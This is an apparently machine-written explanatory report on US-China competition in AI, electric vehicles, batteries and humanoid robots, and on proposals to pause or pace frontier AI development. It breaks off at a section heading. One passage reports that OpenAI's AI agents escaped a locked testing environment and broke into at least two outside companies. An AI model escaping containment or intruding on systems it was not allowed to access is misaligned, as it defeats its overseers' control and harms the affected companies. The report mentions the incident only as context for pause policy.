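# US-China competition in AI, robotics and electric vehicles, and the arguments over pausing AI development

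## What the competition is about and what a pause would be

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence in the world. They also compete in chips, batteries, motors, cars and robots, which AI depends on or will one day run. Both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. During 2026, a growing number of the people who build AI at American companies said the world needed a way to slow its development. The most common reply is to ask whether China would overtake the United States if American AI development slowed, and what would follow. Brookings, a Washington think-tank, titled a 2026 podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

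A country's lead in AI is the number of months the follower needs to reach a capability the leader already has. Suppose, with invented figures, that the American lead is eight months, and that American companies pause development for six months while Chinese companies continue at the same speed. The United States then restarts two months ahead. If it pauses for twelve months, it restarts four months behind. The assumption that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed is doubtful, because they learn a good deal from American models and might slow down once those models stopped improving, though nobody knows by how much.

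The consequences of being overtaken are harder to predict. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over every other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of this belief, argues that it is dangerous whether or not it is true, because a government that thought its rival was about to win might attack the rival's data centres first.

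A few months would matter little if AI improved at a steady, moderate rate. They matter more if AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, because progress then speeds up. This is called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, thinks it has started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its model, Claude, now wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is still unclear how far this will go. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think-tank that takes the risk seriously, allows that even full automation of AI research might only maintain the present trend.

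### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write prose and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems each did one job. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is now well behind, so anyone who drafts a rule about frontier models has to decide whether the rule's definition should change as models improve.

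The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such a model. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (its parameters, or weights) whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage needs a lot of skilled human work. The experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

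The processing power used for all this is called compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Using Epoch's data, Poleg calculates in *Frontier training power draw* that the biggest single training run now draws over 100 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city and some twenty times what GPT-3 needed in 2020. The largest AI data centre that Epoch lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. Companies take less than two years to get the biggest of these sites from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026).

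The training run that produces the finished model accounts for a small part of what an AI company spends on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. A company that is catching up and can see which ideas worked should be able to skip much of that, and so spend a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu checked two smaller Chinese companies and found shares of 22.6% for MiniMax, which fits this expectation, and 12.3% for Z.ai, which barely does. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

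A pause that banned only very large training runs would leave most research compute unrestricted. By early 2026, developers were also getting more of their improvements from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering than from making models bigger, and such a ban would miss some of that work.

Followers have two other shortcuts. The first is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Published parameters can't be recalled, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than with a model they reach only through a company's servers. A pause would therefore leave every open-weight model already published in circulation. The second is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. This can take little data. The *International AI Safety Report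 2026* cites researchers who used as few as 1,000 examples from leading models to produce a highly capable one. Distillation also happens on an industrial scale. Denain and Wu relay Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can't by itself carry the copier past the leader. This is the main reason to doubt that Chinese progress would continue at full speed through an American pause.

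American policy has tried to restrict China's access to chips and, lately, its use of distillation. Export controls are legal limits on selling specified goods abroad, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. The United States began its sweeping controls on China in October 2022. In July 2026 Anthropic called for a "crack down" on distillation, while denying that it had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted. Chips are easier to control than data or ideas because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies, so a government can hope to count them. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, researchers worried about AI safety first popularised the idea of restricting compute, to prevent misuse by anybody, and officials later applied it to China in particular. Restricting compute could also help in a joint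 slowdown, since two governments that wanted to limit training would also begin by counting chips.

### Why cars and robots belong to the same contest

An electric car has a large battery, one or more electric motors, cameras and other sensors, several computers and a lot of software. A humanoid robot has mostly the same parts in smaller sizes, with a motor at each joint. A country with many suppliers of batteries, motors and sensors for cars therefore has a head start in robots, and a company that has learned to make such parts cheaply for one product can often sell them for the other.

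Software links them even more closely. Engineers now use methods developed for language models to train models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts robot-control models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's GR00T N1 as general-purpose AI, alongside chatbots. AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle is known as embodied AI. It lagged behind other general-purpose AI in 2025, when the report's experts gathered their evidence. Most agreed that general-purpose AI could not yet do useful household work with a robot. Anyone building robots in large numbers today is partly betting that the software will catch up with the hardware.

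Trade disputes have already spread from one of these industries to another. After the United States tightened its chip controls, China restricted exports of critical minerals and of rare earths, the metals used in the strong magnets of most electric-car motors. By May 2025, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the likely effects included halted production at electric-vehicle makers. The dispute over AI chips reached carmakers because these materials are a chokepoint, meaning a supply that one country controls and others cannot quickly replace.

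A pause on frontier models would leave most of this competition untouched. Chinese and American factories would keep making batteries, cars and robots as fast as they could sell them, and companies would keep installing the AI that already existed. A pause would put a great deal at stake if national power comes mostly from the models, but less if it comes mostly from factories and the use of AI. In the second case, the United States would have more reason to worry about its manufacturing and its use of AI than about a pause.

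### What people mean by a pause

In the debate people use "pause" for several different things, and the argument about China bears on each of them differently.

A pause in the strict sense is a halt to training more capable frontier models, either for a set time or until a condition is met. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The "Statement on Superintelligence" of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing AI far beyond human ability until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in EA Crux Project's wiki *Pause Advocacy*.

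Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. People who favour pacing may want very different things. Amodei says his plan would not stop model training; companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. IFP has worked out a narrower version, in which the government would name in advance the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI. IFP points out that AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today.

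The best-known document in favour of a pause is "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed in July 2026. They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this distinction was a large part of why so many senior people had been willing to sign.

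A moratorium is an official suspension of an activity, usually by law. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that a push for a moratorium on data centres was "going mainstream" among Democrats in the House of Representatives by mid-July 2026. Such a rule would be easy to enforce because inspectors can see a building site. But a halt to new construction would let companies go on training frontier models in their existing data centres, while depriving hospitals and small firms of computing power they might have put to harmless uses. IFP dislikes the idea and fears that politicians will turn to it if nobody has prepared a better one.

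Then there is the matter of who stops. In a unilateral pause one company or country stops whatever the others do. OpenAI provided a small example in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and no rival had to agree to anything. A conditional pause begins or continues only if named rivals pause too: the United States might, for example, halt training runs above a certain size on the day China did, and resume if China resumed. Anthropic's call in June 2026 for a globally coordinated pause mechanism was in this spirit. (The 2025 statement on superintelligence has conditions as well, but they concern safety and public consent, and a rival's conduct does not come into them.)

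The fear of China is strongest as an argument against a unilateral pause. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all held back, but any company that holds back alone loses. A conditional pause avoids this problem in principle, because neither side stops unless the other does. But each side then needs a way to verify that the other has stopped, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

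### How the contest and the slowdown debate developed

In 2015 China's government published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that chose ten sectors for state support, including electric vehicles, robotics and information technology, which covers chips. A national AI plan followed in 2017, with the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The American chip controls came in October 2022 and the first pause letter in March 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and many people concluded that the controls had not kept Chinese firms from building advanced AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. In 2026 the slowdown debate moved inside the companies, with Anthropic's call in June, OpenAI's disclosure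 and the employees' statement in July, and Amodei's essay on 12 September. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay within hours, according to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By November analysts saw new American curbs on AI chips as one of the threats to the truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

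The people in this debate fall into several overlapping camps. The Trump administration wants the United States to win and to accept no international limits. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Amodei and IFP would preserve or extend the American lead and use the time it gives for safety; IFP would do this partly through tighter chip controls. Many of the employees who signed in July put more weight on an agreement between countries, because they think no company or country can safely slow down alone. Others, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, find pacing far too mild. Soares objects that no security measure will contain machines that can improve themselves. *A Costly Illusion of Control* and other critiques of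 the idea of a race argue that nobody can win it and that the effort to hold China back has blocked the cooperation that safety requires. The Chinese government also aims to lead in AI, and says it wants the two countries to coordinate on the risks. In November, Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control, according to the official account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

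## How China came to lead in electric vehicles and batteries

Electric vehicles offer the longest record of Chinese industry catching up with foreign rivals and then passing them. Factories in China made 16 million of the nearly 22 million electric cars produced worldwide in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), which counts plug-in hybrids as electric. Foreign companies own some of those factories, but Chinese carmakers still supplied 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide, compared with about 15% for North American carmakers, according to Engineering News' *Nearly 30% of all new cars sold this year to be electric* (2026).

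China makes an even larger share of the world's battery cells, at over 80%. CATL, the largest battery maker, had about 40% more revenue in 2025 than the four leading Korean and Japanese producers combined. BYD makes both cars and their batteries. Using company reports, Zhu and Guo found in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* that BYD's revenue grew from 130 billion yuan in 2018 to 804 billion in 2025.

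No American company comes close in batteries. Tesla makes few of its own cells and buys most of its batteries from Panasonic, LG and CATL. Leaving aside joint ventures with Asian producers, North American companies own over 35% of the battery-making capacity in the United States, but the IEA found that they made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold in 2025. Getting a battery factory to run well usually takes more than five years.

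### From subsidies to scale

The Chinese government began in 2009 by giving rebates to people who bought electric cars, and later also exempted the cars from the 10% sales tax. *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes two further measures that cost the state little. Cities made licence plates easier to get for electric cars than for petrol ones, and a credit system pushed carmakers to make a growing share of their cars electric.

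Local governments backed individual companies. In 2020 the city of Hefei put 5 billion yuan into NIO, a struggling electric carmaker, for 17% of its core business, and later sold most of the stake. Provinces and cities also offered cheap land, electricity and credit. Each wanted its own carmaker, which is a large part of why China still had about 200 electric vehicle producers in 2024.

The most contentious step was to limit the subsidies, for some years, to carmakers that used batteries from an approved list of domestic producers. Korean and Japanese companies had better batteries at the time but lost access to most of the world's fastest-growing market. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a research brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on China's economy, says the rule pushed BYD and CATL to scale up quickly, after which their costs fell faster than those of Panasonic and Samsung. The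 brief adds that the timing mattered because Chinese producers were still catching up. Kwon, one of the economists behind the underlying study, told a seminar at the University of Chicago's energy institute, EPIC (2024), that the rule had taken a good deal of business from foreign producers and reduced the benefit that other countries got from China's subsidies.

Economists describe the gain from experience with a learning curve, the regular fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. If the first unit costs C₁, unit number n costs

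C(n) = C₁ × n^(−b)

where b expresses how fast producers learn. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, meaning the percentage by which each doubling cuts the cost, is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Three doublings multiply output by eight and bring the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of where it started. A battery that cost $100 now costs $51. The same sum shows what a latecomer is up against: a company with an eighth of the leader's experience would have nearly twice the leader's costs, if it could learn only from its own production.

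The estimated learning rate for car batteries is lower. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 9.2%, using a model of the world industry based on data on car models and their battery suppliers. At that rate, three doublings of output would lower the cost only to about 75% of its starting level, and a thousandfold increase only to about 38%. Yet battery costs fell by more than 90% in a decade, so other factors must account for much of the fall, among them cheaper chemistries, research and bigger plants.

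The 9.2% understates the importance of learning, however, because learning also increases the effect of subsidies. Subsidies raise sales, battery makers gain experience and produce cheaper batteries, and sales rise again. In the economists' model, subsidies alone raised worldwide sales of electric vehicles by 29.9%, but subsidies and learning together raised them by 170%, according to a University of Chicago summary.

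The size of China's industry attracted suppliers. China now makes about 85% of the active material for car-battery cathodes (positive electrodes) and more than 90% of that for anodes (negative electrodes). When a machine at a Chinese battery factory is faulty, its manufacturer can get there quickly, whereas new plants in Europe and America lack both specialists and equipment makers. The concentration of suppliers also made it easier for companies from other industries to start making cars. The phone maker Xiaomi launched its first car in March 2024, soon after news broke that Apple was dropping a similar project.

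Chinese companies also committed early to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a battery chemistry that needs no nickel or cobalt. LFP packs hold less energy for their weight than the main nickel-based kind, but in 2025 they were more than 40% cheaper per kilowatt-hour. They now supply over half of the world's electric-car battery capacity, and nearly all of the material for them comes from China.

With so many producers, a price war followed that squeezed carmakers' margins at home, so they looked for better ones abroad. Electric-car exports doubled to more than 2.5 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, total car sales in China fell by over 20%, or about 2.5 million cars, while electric-car exports rose by over 120%, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). Exports of electric vehicles, lithium batteries and solar cells reached $118.4 billion in the same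 six months, up 51.6% from a year earlier, according to official data cited in Caixin Global's *Economist Challenges OECD View That Subsidies Fueled China's Emerging Industries* (2026).

Many of these cars went to poorer countries. Outside China, Europe and the United States, cars imported from China made up 55% of electric-car sales in 2025, up from about 10% in 2021. Chinese companies made four in five of the Chinese-built electric cars sold abroad in 2025, whereas foreign companies such as Tesla had made most of them in 2021.

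### How much the state paid

Estimates of the subsidies differ by tens of billions of dollars, mainly because they include different things. The CSIS estimate, the broadest for electric vehicles alone, is $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023. It includes buyers' rebates, the sales-tax exemption, charging points and other infrastructure, research programmes and government purchases of vehicles. It leaves out cheap land, electricity and credit, investments by cities and provinces, and all subsidies to battery makers and mining companies. CATL alone reported $809 million in government subsidies for 2023.

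The tax exemption is the least certain part of the estimate. CSIS calculated that it was worth $39.6 billion in 2023, but China's tax office reported $17.2 billion. Using the tax office's figure reduces total support that year from $45.3 billion to $22.9 billion. Even by CSIS's higher estimate, support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, less than the $7,500 tax credit that American buyers of qualifying cars then received. CSIS still thinks the subsidies distorted competition, because they lasted 15 years and the estimate leaves out so much other support.

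In *Foul Play?*, Bickenbach, Dohse and colleagues (2024) of Germany's Kiel Institute found that direct subsidies to BYD rose from about €0.2 billion in 2020 to €2.1 billion in 2022. Zhu and Guo of the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think-tank, write that BYD's subsidies stayed at around 2–3 billion yuan a year from 2018 to 2025. Kiel's figure for 2022 is roughly 15 billion yuan, so the two estimates must cover different items in BYD's accounts. Neither includes the tax exemption for BYD's customers, which is far larger for the industry as a whole.

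The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, compared 525 large manufacturers in 15 industries over 2005–2024. It counted grants, tax concessions and below-market loans, and found that Chinese firms received three to eight times as much support as firms in its member countries (OECD, 2026). The South China Morning Post reported that this support averaged nearly 2.5% of revenue for Chinese firms and 0.9% for North American firms. The OECD linked 60% of Chinese firms' gains in market share to subsidies, but that figure covers steel, ships, solar panels and chips as well as cars, so it isn't an estimate for electric vehicles alone.

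About two-thirds of the Chinese total consists of cheap loans. Without them, Chinese firms would have received about as much as North American ones. The estimate for the loans depends on how much interest the firms would normally have paid. Zhu and Guo object that the OECD treated China's benchmark lending rate as the rate for the safest borrowers and added a premium for everyone else. They write that the benchmark is in practice close to an average, since banks made 48.8% of their loans below it in March 2026. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that the firms borrowed at normal rates. CSIS cites a World Bank report which found that the Chinese car industry borrowed at roughly 2% in 2022, half the average for commercial and industrial loans. Banks don't normally offer such low rates to an industry in which few new entrants make money.

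The evidence supports Zhu and Guo better about the present. BYD's direct subsidies equalled 58% of its net profit in 2018 but only about 7% in 2025, when its profit was 33.8 billion yuan. BYD would still be profitable without them. Subsidies seem to have mattered most for early sales, when Chinese electric cars were poor and few people would have paid full price for them.

### Overcapacity or efficiency

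American and European officials say that China has too many factories and sells the surplus abroad at prices no unsubsidised company could match. The claim of excess capacity is easy to support. At the end of 2025, the world's battery plants could make over 4 terawatt-hours a year, with more than 80% of that capacity in China, while buyers installed about 1.7. Those capacity figures are nominal, and new plants take years to approach them, but there is still a surplus. Car exports have also exceeded foreign sales. By mid-2026, over a million electric cars that had left China in the previous 18 months had not yet been registered to a buyer.

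Some companies are also selling at a loss. Many leading producers of cathode material have lost money since 2023 but kept expanding. Their losses help keep Chinese batteries cheap, but the IEA doubts that the producers can sustain them.

The Chinese commerce ministry replied in June that the OECD's report overlooked scale, production efficiency and better technology, according to the South China Morning Post. Good evidence supports this. CATL's operating margin was 18% in 2025, which makes it unlikely that it sells below cost. The IEA's *Why are electric cars made in China so much cheaper* (2026) attributes over 40% of the gap in battery production costs between China and Europe to manufacturing efficiency. China also makes petrol cars for 30% less than Germany does, partly because its labour costs are three to five times lower than in most advanced economies. The agency concludes that subsidies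 helped Chinese companies reach their present scale but can't by themselves explain the lower prices.

Cathode material accounts for 25–30% of the cost of an LFP cell, so if its makers raised their prices by a fifth to return to profit, the cell would cost roughly 5–6% more. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports that BloombergNEF's survey of 1 December 2026 put the average battery pack at $88 per kilowatt-hour in China, $130 in Europe and $145 in North America. Adding 6% to the Chinese price would barely narrow the gap. Other suppliers may be losing money too, so the true increase is probably larger, but most of China's advantage would survive the end of the price war.

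Carmaking in China is therefore efficient and oversized at once. Foreign competitors suffer from both, and a tariff can't make their factories more efficient.

Beijing has its own reasons to dislike the price war, which reduces profits, wages and tax revenue. Since 2025 officials have campaigned against what they call "involution", competition so fierce that everyone works harder without gaining anything. Regulators summoned the carmakers in June 2025, and the largest promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days. In January 2026 the government began to require export licences for battery-electric cars, apparently because it feared that careless exporters would damage the reputation of Chinese brands. It has also made batteries more expensive. It cut the tax rebate on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April 2026, will abolish it on 1 January 2027, and introduced a 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion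 batteries in September, as 陆 (2026) reported in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

These measures may have helped to end the fall in prices. Battery packs in China cost 2% more in 2026 than a year earlier. The worldwide average rose by 5%, to $117, only the second yearly increase since BloombergNEF began its survey in 2010. Most of the increase came from demand for batteries that store electricity for power grids and data centres, while packs for electric vehicles rose by 2%. The campaign has done less to reduce the number of cars made, because companies that can't sell at home have exported more.

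### What other countries did about it

The United States chose to keep Chinese cars out. In May 2024 the Biden administration set a 100% tariff on Chinese electric vehicles. CSIS found no calculation of particular subsidies behind the rate and took it to be a guess at what would stop Chinese companies from trying to enter the market. The tariff doesn't apply to cars that a Chinese company builds in America, so the Commerce Department added a rule in January 2025 on national security grounds. Starting with the 2027 model year, the rule bars cars whose internet connection software or self-driving software comes from companies tied to China. It extends to connection hardware in the 2030 model year. Officials feared that such cars could collect data on Americans or that somebody in China could interfere with them remotely.

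The Trump administration and Congress then removed much of the support for American electric cars. The federal tax credit for buyers ended in the third quarter of 2025, and the government loosened the fuel-economy rules. The IEA now expects electric cars to make up just over 10% of new American car sales in 2030, whereas carmakers would have needed more than 50% under the old rules.

American battery plants have too few customers. Companies have committed to enough capacity by 2030 to make nearly twice as many batteries as the country is likely to need in 2035. Tax credits for battery production remain, and some producers depend on them. LG's battery company would have lost about $650 million in 2024 without them. Several producers have turned to grid storage, which is growing but can't replace the car market. If experience makes batteries cheaper, a small home market will also slow American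 producers' efforts to cut costs.

Trade protection makes batteries more expensive for buyers. Battery prices in North America rose by 16% in 2026, mainly because of tariffs and more local production, while in Europe they fell by 4%. The average battery-electric car in the United States has a pack of about 90 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $13,000 at the North American average price and $7,900 at the Chinese one. These averages mix different kinds of batteries, so the difference for any given car could be larger or smaller. On the other hand, the United States was the only major market where Chinese battery makers lost market share in 2025, and they hold just over 5% of it.

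Canada had matched the American 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, but in early 2026 it agreed to lower the tariff, at first for only about 50,000 cars, in exchange for lower Chinese tariffs on Canadian farm products. Mexico, by contrast, was due to raise its tariff on cars from China and several other Asian countries to 50% in January 2026. According to the IEA (2026), imports from China had brought the average price of a battery-electric car in Mexico down to that of a conventional one.

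The European Union investigated first and set a separate duty for each manufacturer based on the subsidies it found, with provisional rates from 17.4% to 38.1% on top of its ordinary tariff. The duties run until the end of 2029. Since January 2026, carmakers have been able to offer to charge a minimum price instead, and Volkswagen's joint venture in Anhui was the first to file an offer. The duties have helped keep Chinese imports below a fifth of EU electric-car sales, but Chinese producers supplied over half of the EU's car batteries in 2025, almost double their share in 2023.

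In March 2026 the European Commission proposed something closer to the methods of China, which demanded joint ventures of foreign carmakers from the mid-1990s. Large battery or electric-car investors from a country with more than 40% of world capacity would have to meet at least four conditions from a list that includes taking no more than 49% of a joint venture and licensing their know-how to Europeans. By May the Commission had concluded that the present trade relationship with China was "not sustainable", Euronews (2026) reported, but member states had not yet debated the proposal.

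China is likely to keep its lead for some time. If governments follow their stated policies, the IEA expects it to make just under 60% of the world's electric cars and two-thirds of the batteries in 2035.

### Whether AI can follow the same route

Mazzocco (2023), a specialist on Chinese industrial policy, told a US congressional commission that China's support for electric vehicles was among its most successful recent industrial policies. Officials backed hundreds of companies and wasted a great deal of money on the losers, while BYD and CATL emerged through competition, so the policy's success doesn't show that officials are good at choosing companies. Xing, Liu and Zhang likewise argue that neither the subsidies nor the competition would have been enough alone. The state succeeded in guaranteeing buyers for long enough that the surviving companies became good at manufacturing.

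Rebates for electric car buyers worked because Chinese companies could get everything they needed to build the cars. Foreign carmakers brought their technology to China through joint ventures, the electric motor made a car simpler to build, and no foreign government tried to stop Chinese companies from buying battery machinery. In AI, the scarce input is compute, and American export controls limit how much of it China can buy. Rebates for users of Chinese chatbots would therefore raise demand for chips without increasing the supply.

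Chinese governments subsidise chipmaking directly, and the OECD lists semiconductors among the most heavily supported industries. By Zhu and Guo's count, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, received subsidies worth 2.3% of its revenue in 2025, compared with 0.3% for BYD. SMIC's subsidies equalled 22% of its profit. After years of support, SMIC still relies on the state in a way that BYD no longer does.

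The battery rule helped BYD and CATL by forcing Chinese carmakers to buy from them while the two battery makers were still behind foreign rivals. American export controls may help Chinese chipmakers in a similar way, since a Chinese AI company that can't buy the best foreign chips has to buy domestic ones. Whether the chipmakers then learn as the battery makers did depends on whether they can get good enough chipmaking machines.

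Low cost also matters less at the frontier of AI than in the car market. A buyer may well prefer a car that is nearly as good and costs a third less, but a country that fears its rival will reach some dangerous capability first gains little from getting last year's AI model at a lower price. Low cost matters more when companies are deciding whether to use an existing model. It matters most in robots, which share many parts with electric cars.

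## Factory robots and humanoid robots

Factories in China install more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and Chinese companies ship nearly all of the world's humanoid robots. These two facts concern very different machines, though people often cite them together as proof that China leads in robotics. An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm, fixed to the floor, that welds or lifts the same parts thousands of times a day. Manufacturers have bought these arms for decades because they save money. A humanoid robot has a head, two arms and usually two legs, though some roll on wheels. Most humanoids sold so far perform on stage, greet customers or serve as laboratory equipment.

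Nobody has yet built a general-purpose robot, meaning one that could enter an unfamiliar kitchen or workshop and do most of what people asked of it.

### Robots already at work

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The figures are from the annual count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body in Frankfurt. In 2024 China installed 295,000 of about 542,000 worldwide. The United States overtook Japan in 2025 to become the second-largest market, with only about 38,500 new robots, according to 李's *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (2026). Installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Factories worldwide now have 5 million robots in use. China alone had just over 2 million at the end of 2024, according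 to Newsgd's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations*.

Chinese robot makers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%. Their share fell from 57% in 2024 because their sales in China grew by 15% while foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27%. Foreign suppliers may have grown faster partly because car factories, where foreign brands have long been strong, installed 38% more robots than in 2024. Chinese companies have not displaced foreign rivals as they did in batteries, but they have a home market nine times the size of the American one in which to gain experience and cut costs.

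China looks much less automated when robots are counted per worker. It has 166 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, which ranks it 22nd in the world, The Robot Report wrote in April 2026. South Korea has 1,220, Germany 449, Japan 446 and the United States 307, according to Robotics 24/7's *IFR report*. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) had earlier put China at 470, ahead of Germany and Japan, but lowered the figure after Chinese statisticians updated their employment data. The lower figure implies that China's 2 million robots work alongside some 120 million people. Many of those people do jobs that existing robots could do, so China can go on automating for years without any advance in AI. The IFR expects China's robot installations to grow by 5–10% a year until 2029.

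### Who makes humanoids, and who buys them

Estimates of humanoid sales vary by a factor of two. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Zhang Feng, who heads another Chinese industry body, claimed more than 40,000, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The counts probably differ because the organizations include different machines. Estimates of China's share range only from 95% to 97%.

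Humanoid robot shipments are clearly growing. Smart Analytics counted only 5,100 in the first half of 2025, GDN Online reported. Companies shipped more than 16,000 between July and September 2026, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to the latest Counterpoint figures, reported in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

The table below gives shipments for the best-known makers. The 2025 figures come from the research firm Omdia, as reported in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), a January TechNode report, Fortune (2026) and Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. The 2026 figures combine estimates from Smart Analytics and Counterpoint. The Chinese maker Leju was fifth in Counterpoint's ranking, with 650 robots. Neither American company made the top five, so each must have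 shipped fewer than that.

| Maker | Country | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | about 5,200 | 8,400–9,700 |
| Unitree | China | 4,200 to over 5,000 | 5,900 to over 7,000 |
| UBTech | China | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Tesla | United States | 150–500 | under 650 |
| Figure | United States | 150–500 | under 650 |

Unitree's success is due in large part to its low prices. It launched the child-sized G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025, so an ordinary university laboratory could afford a humanoid. UBTech and Figure mostly negotiate contracts with companies. Elon Musk has suggested a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for Tesla's Optimus once Tesla mass-produces it.

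Shows and other entertainment brought in 26% of the humanoid robot industry's revenue in 2025, and producing training data for robots brought in another 22%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Manufacturing accounted for 17% and warehouses for 6%. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were split similarly by the firm's count, with more than 60% of the robots going to entertainment, data production and research, about 19% to reception and other services, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses.

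Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. China installed about as many industrial robots every four days in 2025. Smart Analytics put industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of humanoid shipments, but commercial uses include entertainment, such as dancing in shopping centres.

Some humanoid robots are already doing factory work. AgiBot has groups of its G2 robots on production lines at the consumer electronics maker Longcheer and the car parts maker Joyson. Galbot, a Beijing company, tested its robots on battery lines at CATL. UBTech raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory model, from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. These robots mostly carry, sort and inspect things, and many of the lines are still trials.

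### What is inside a humanoid

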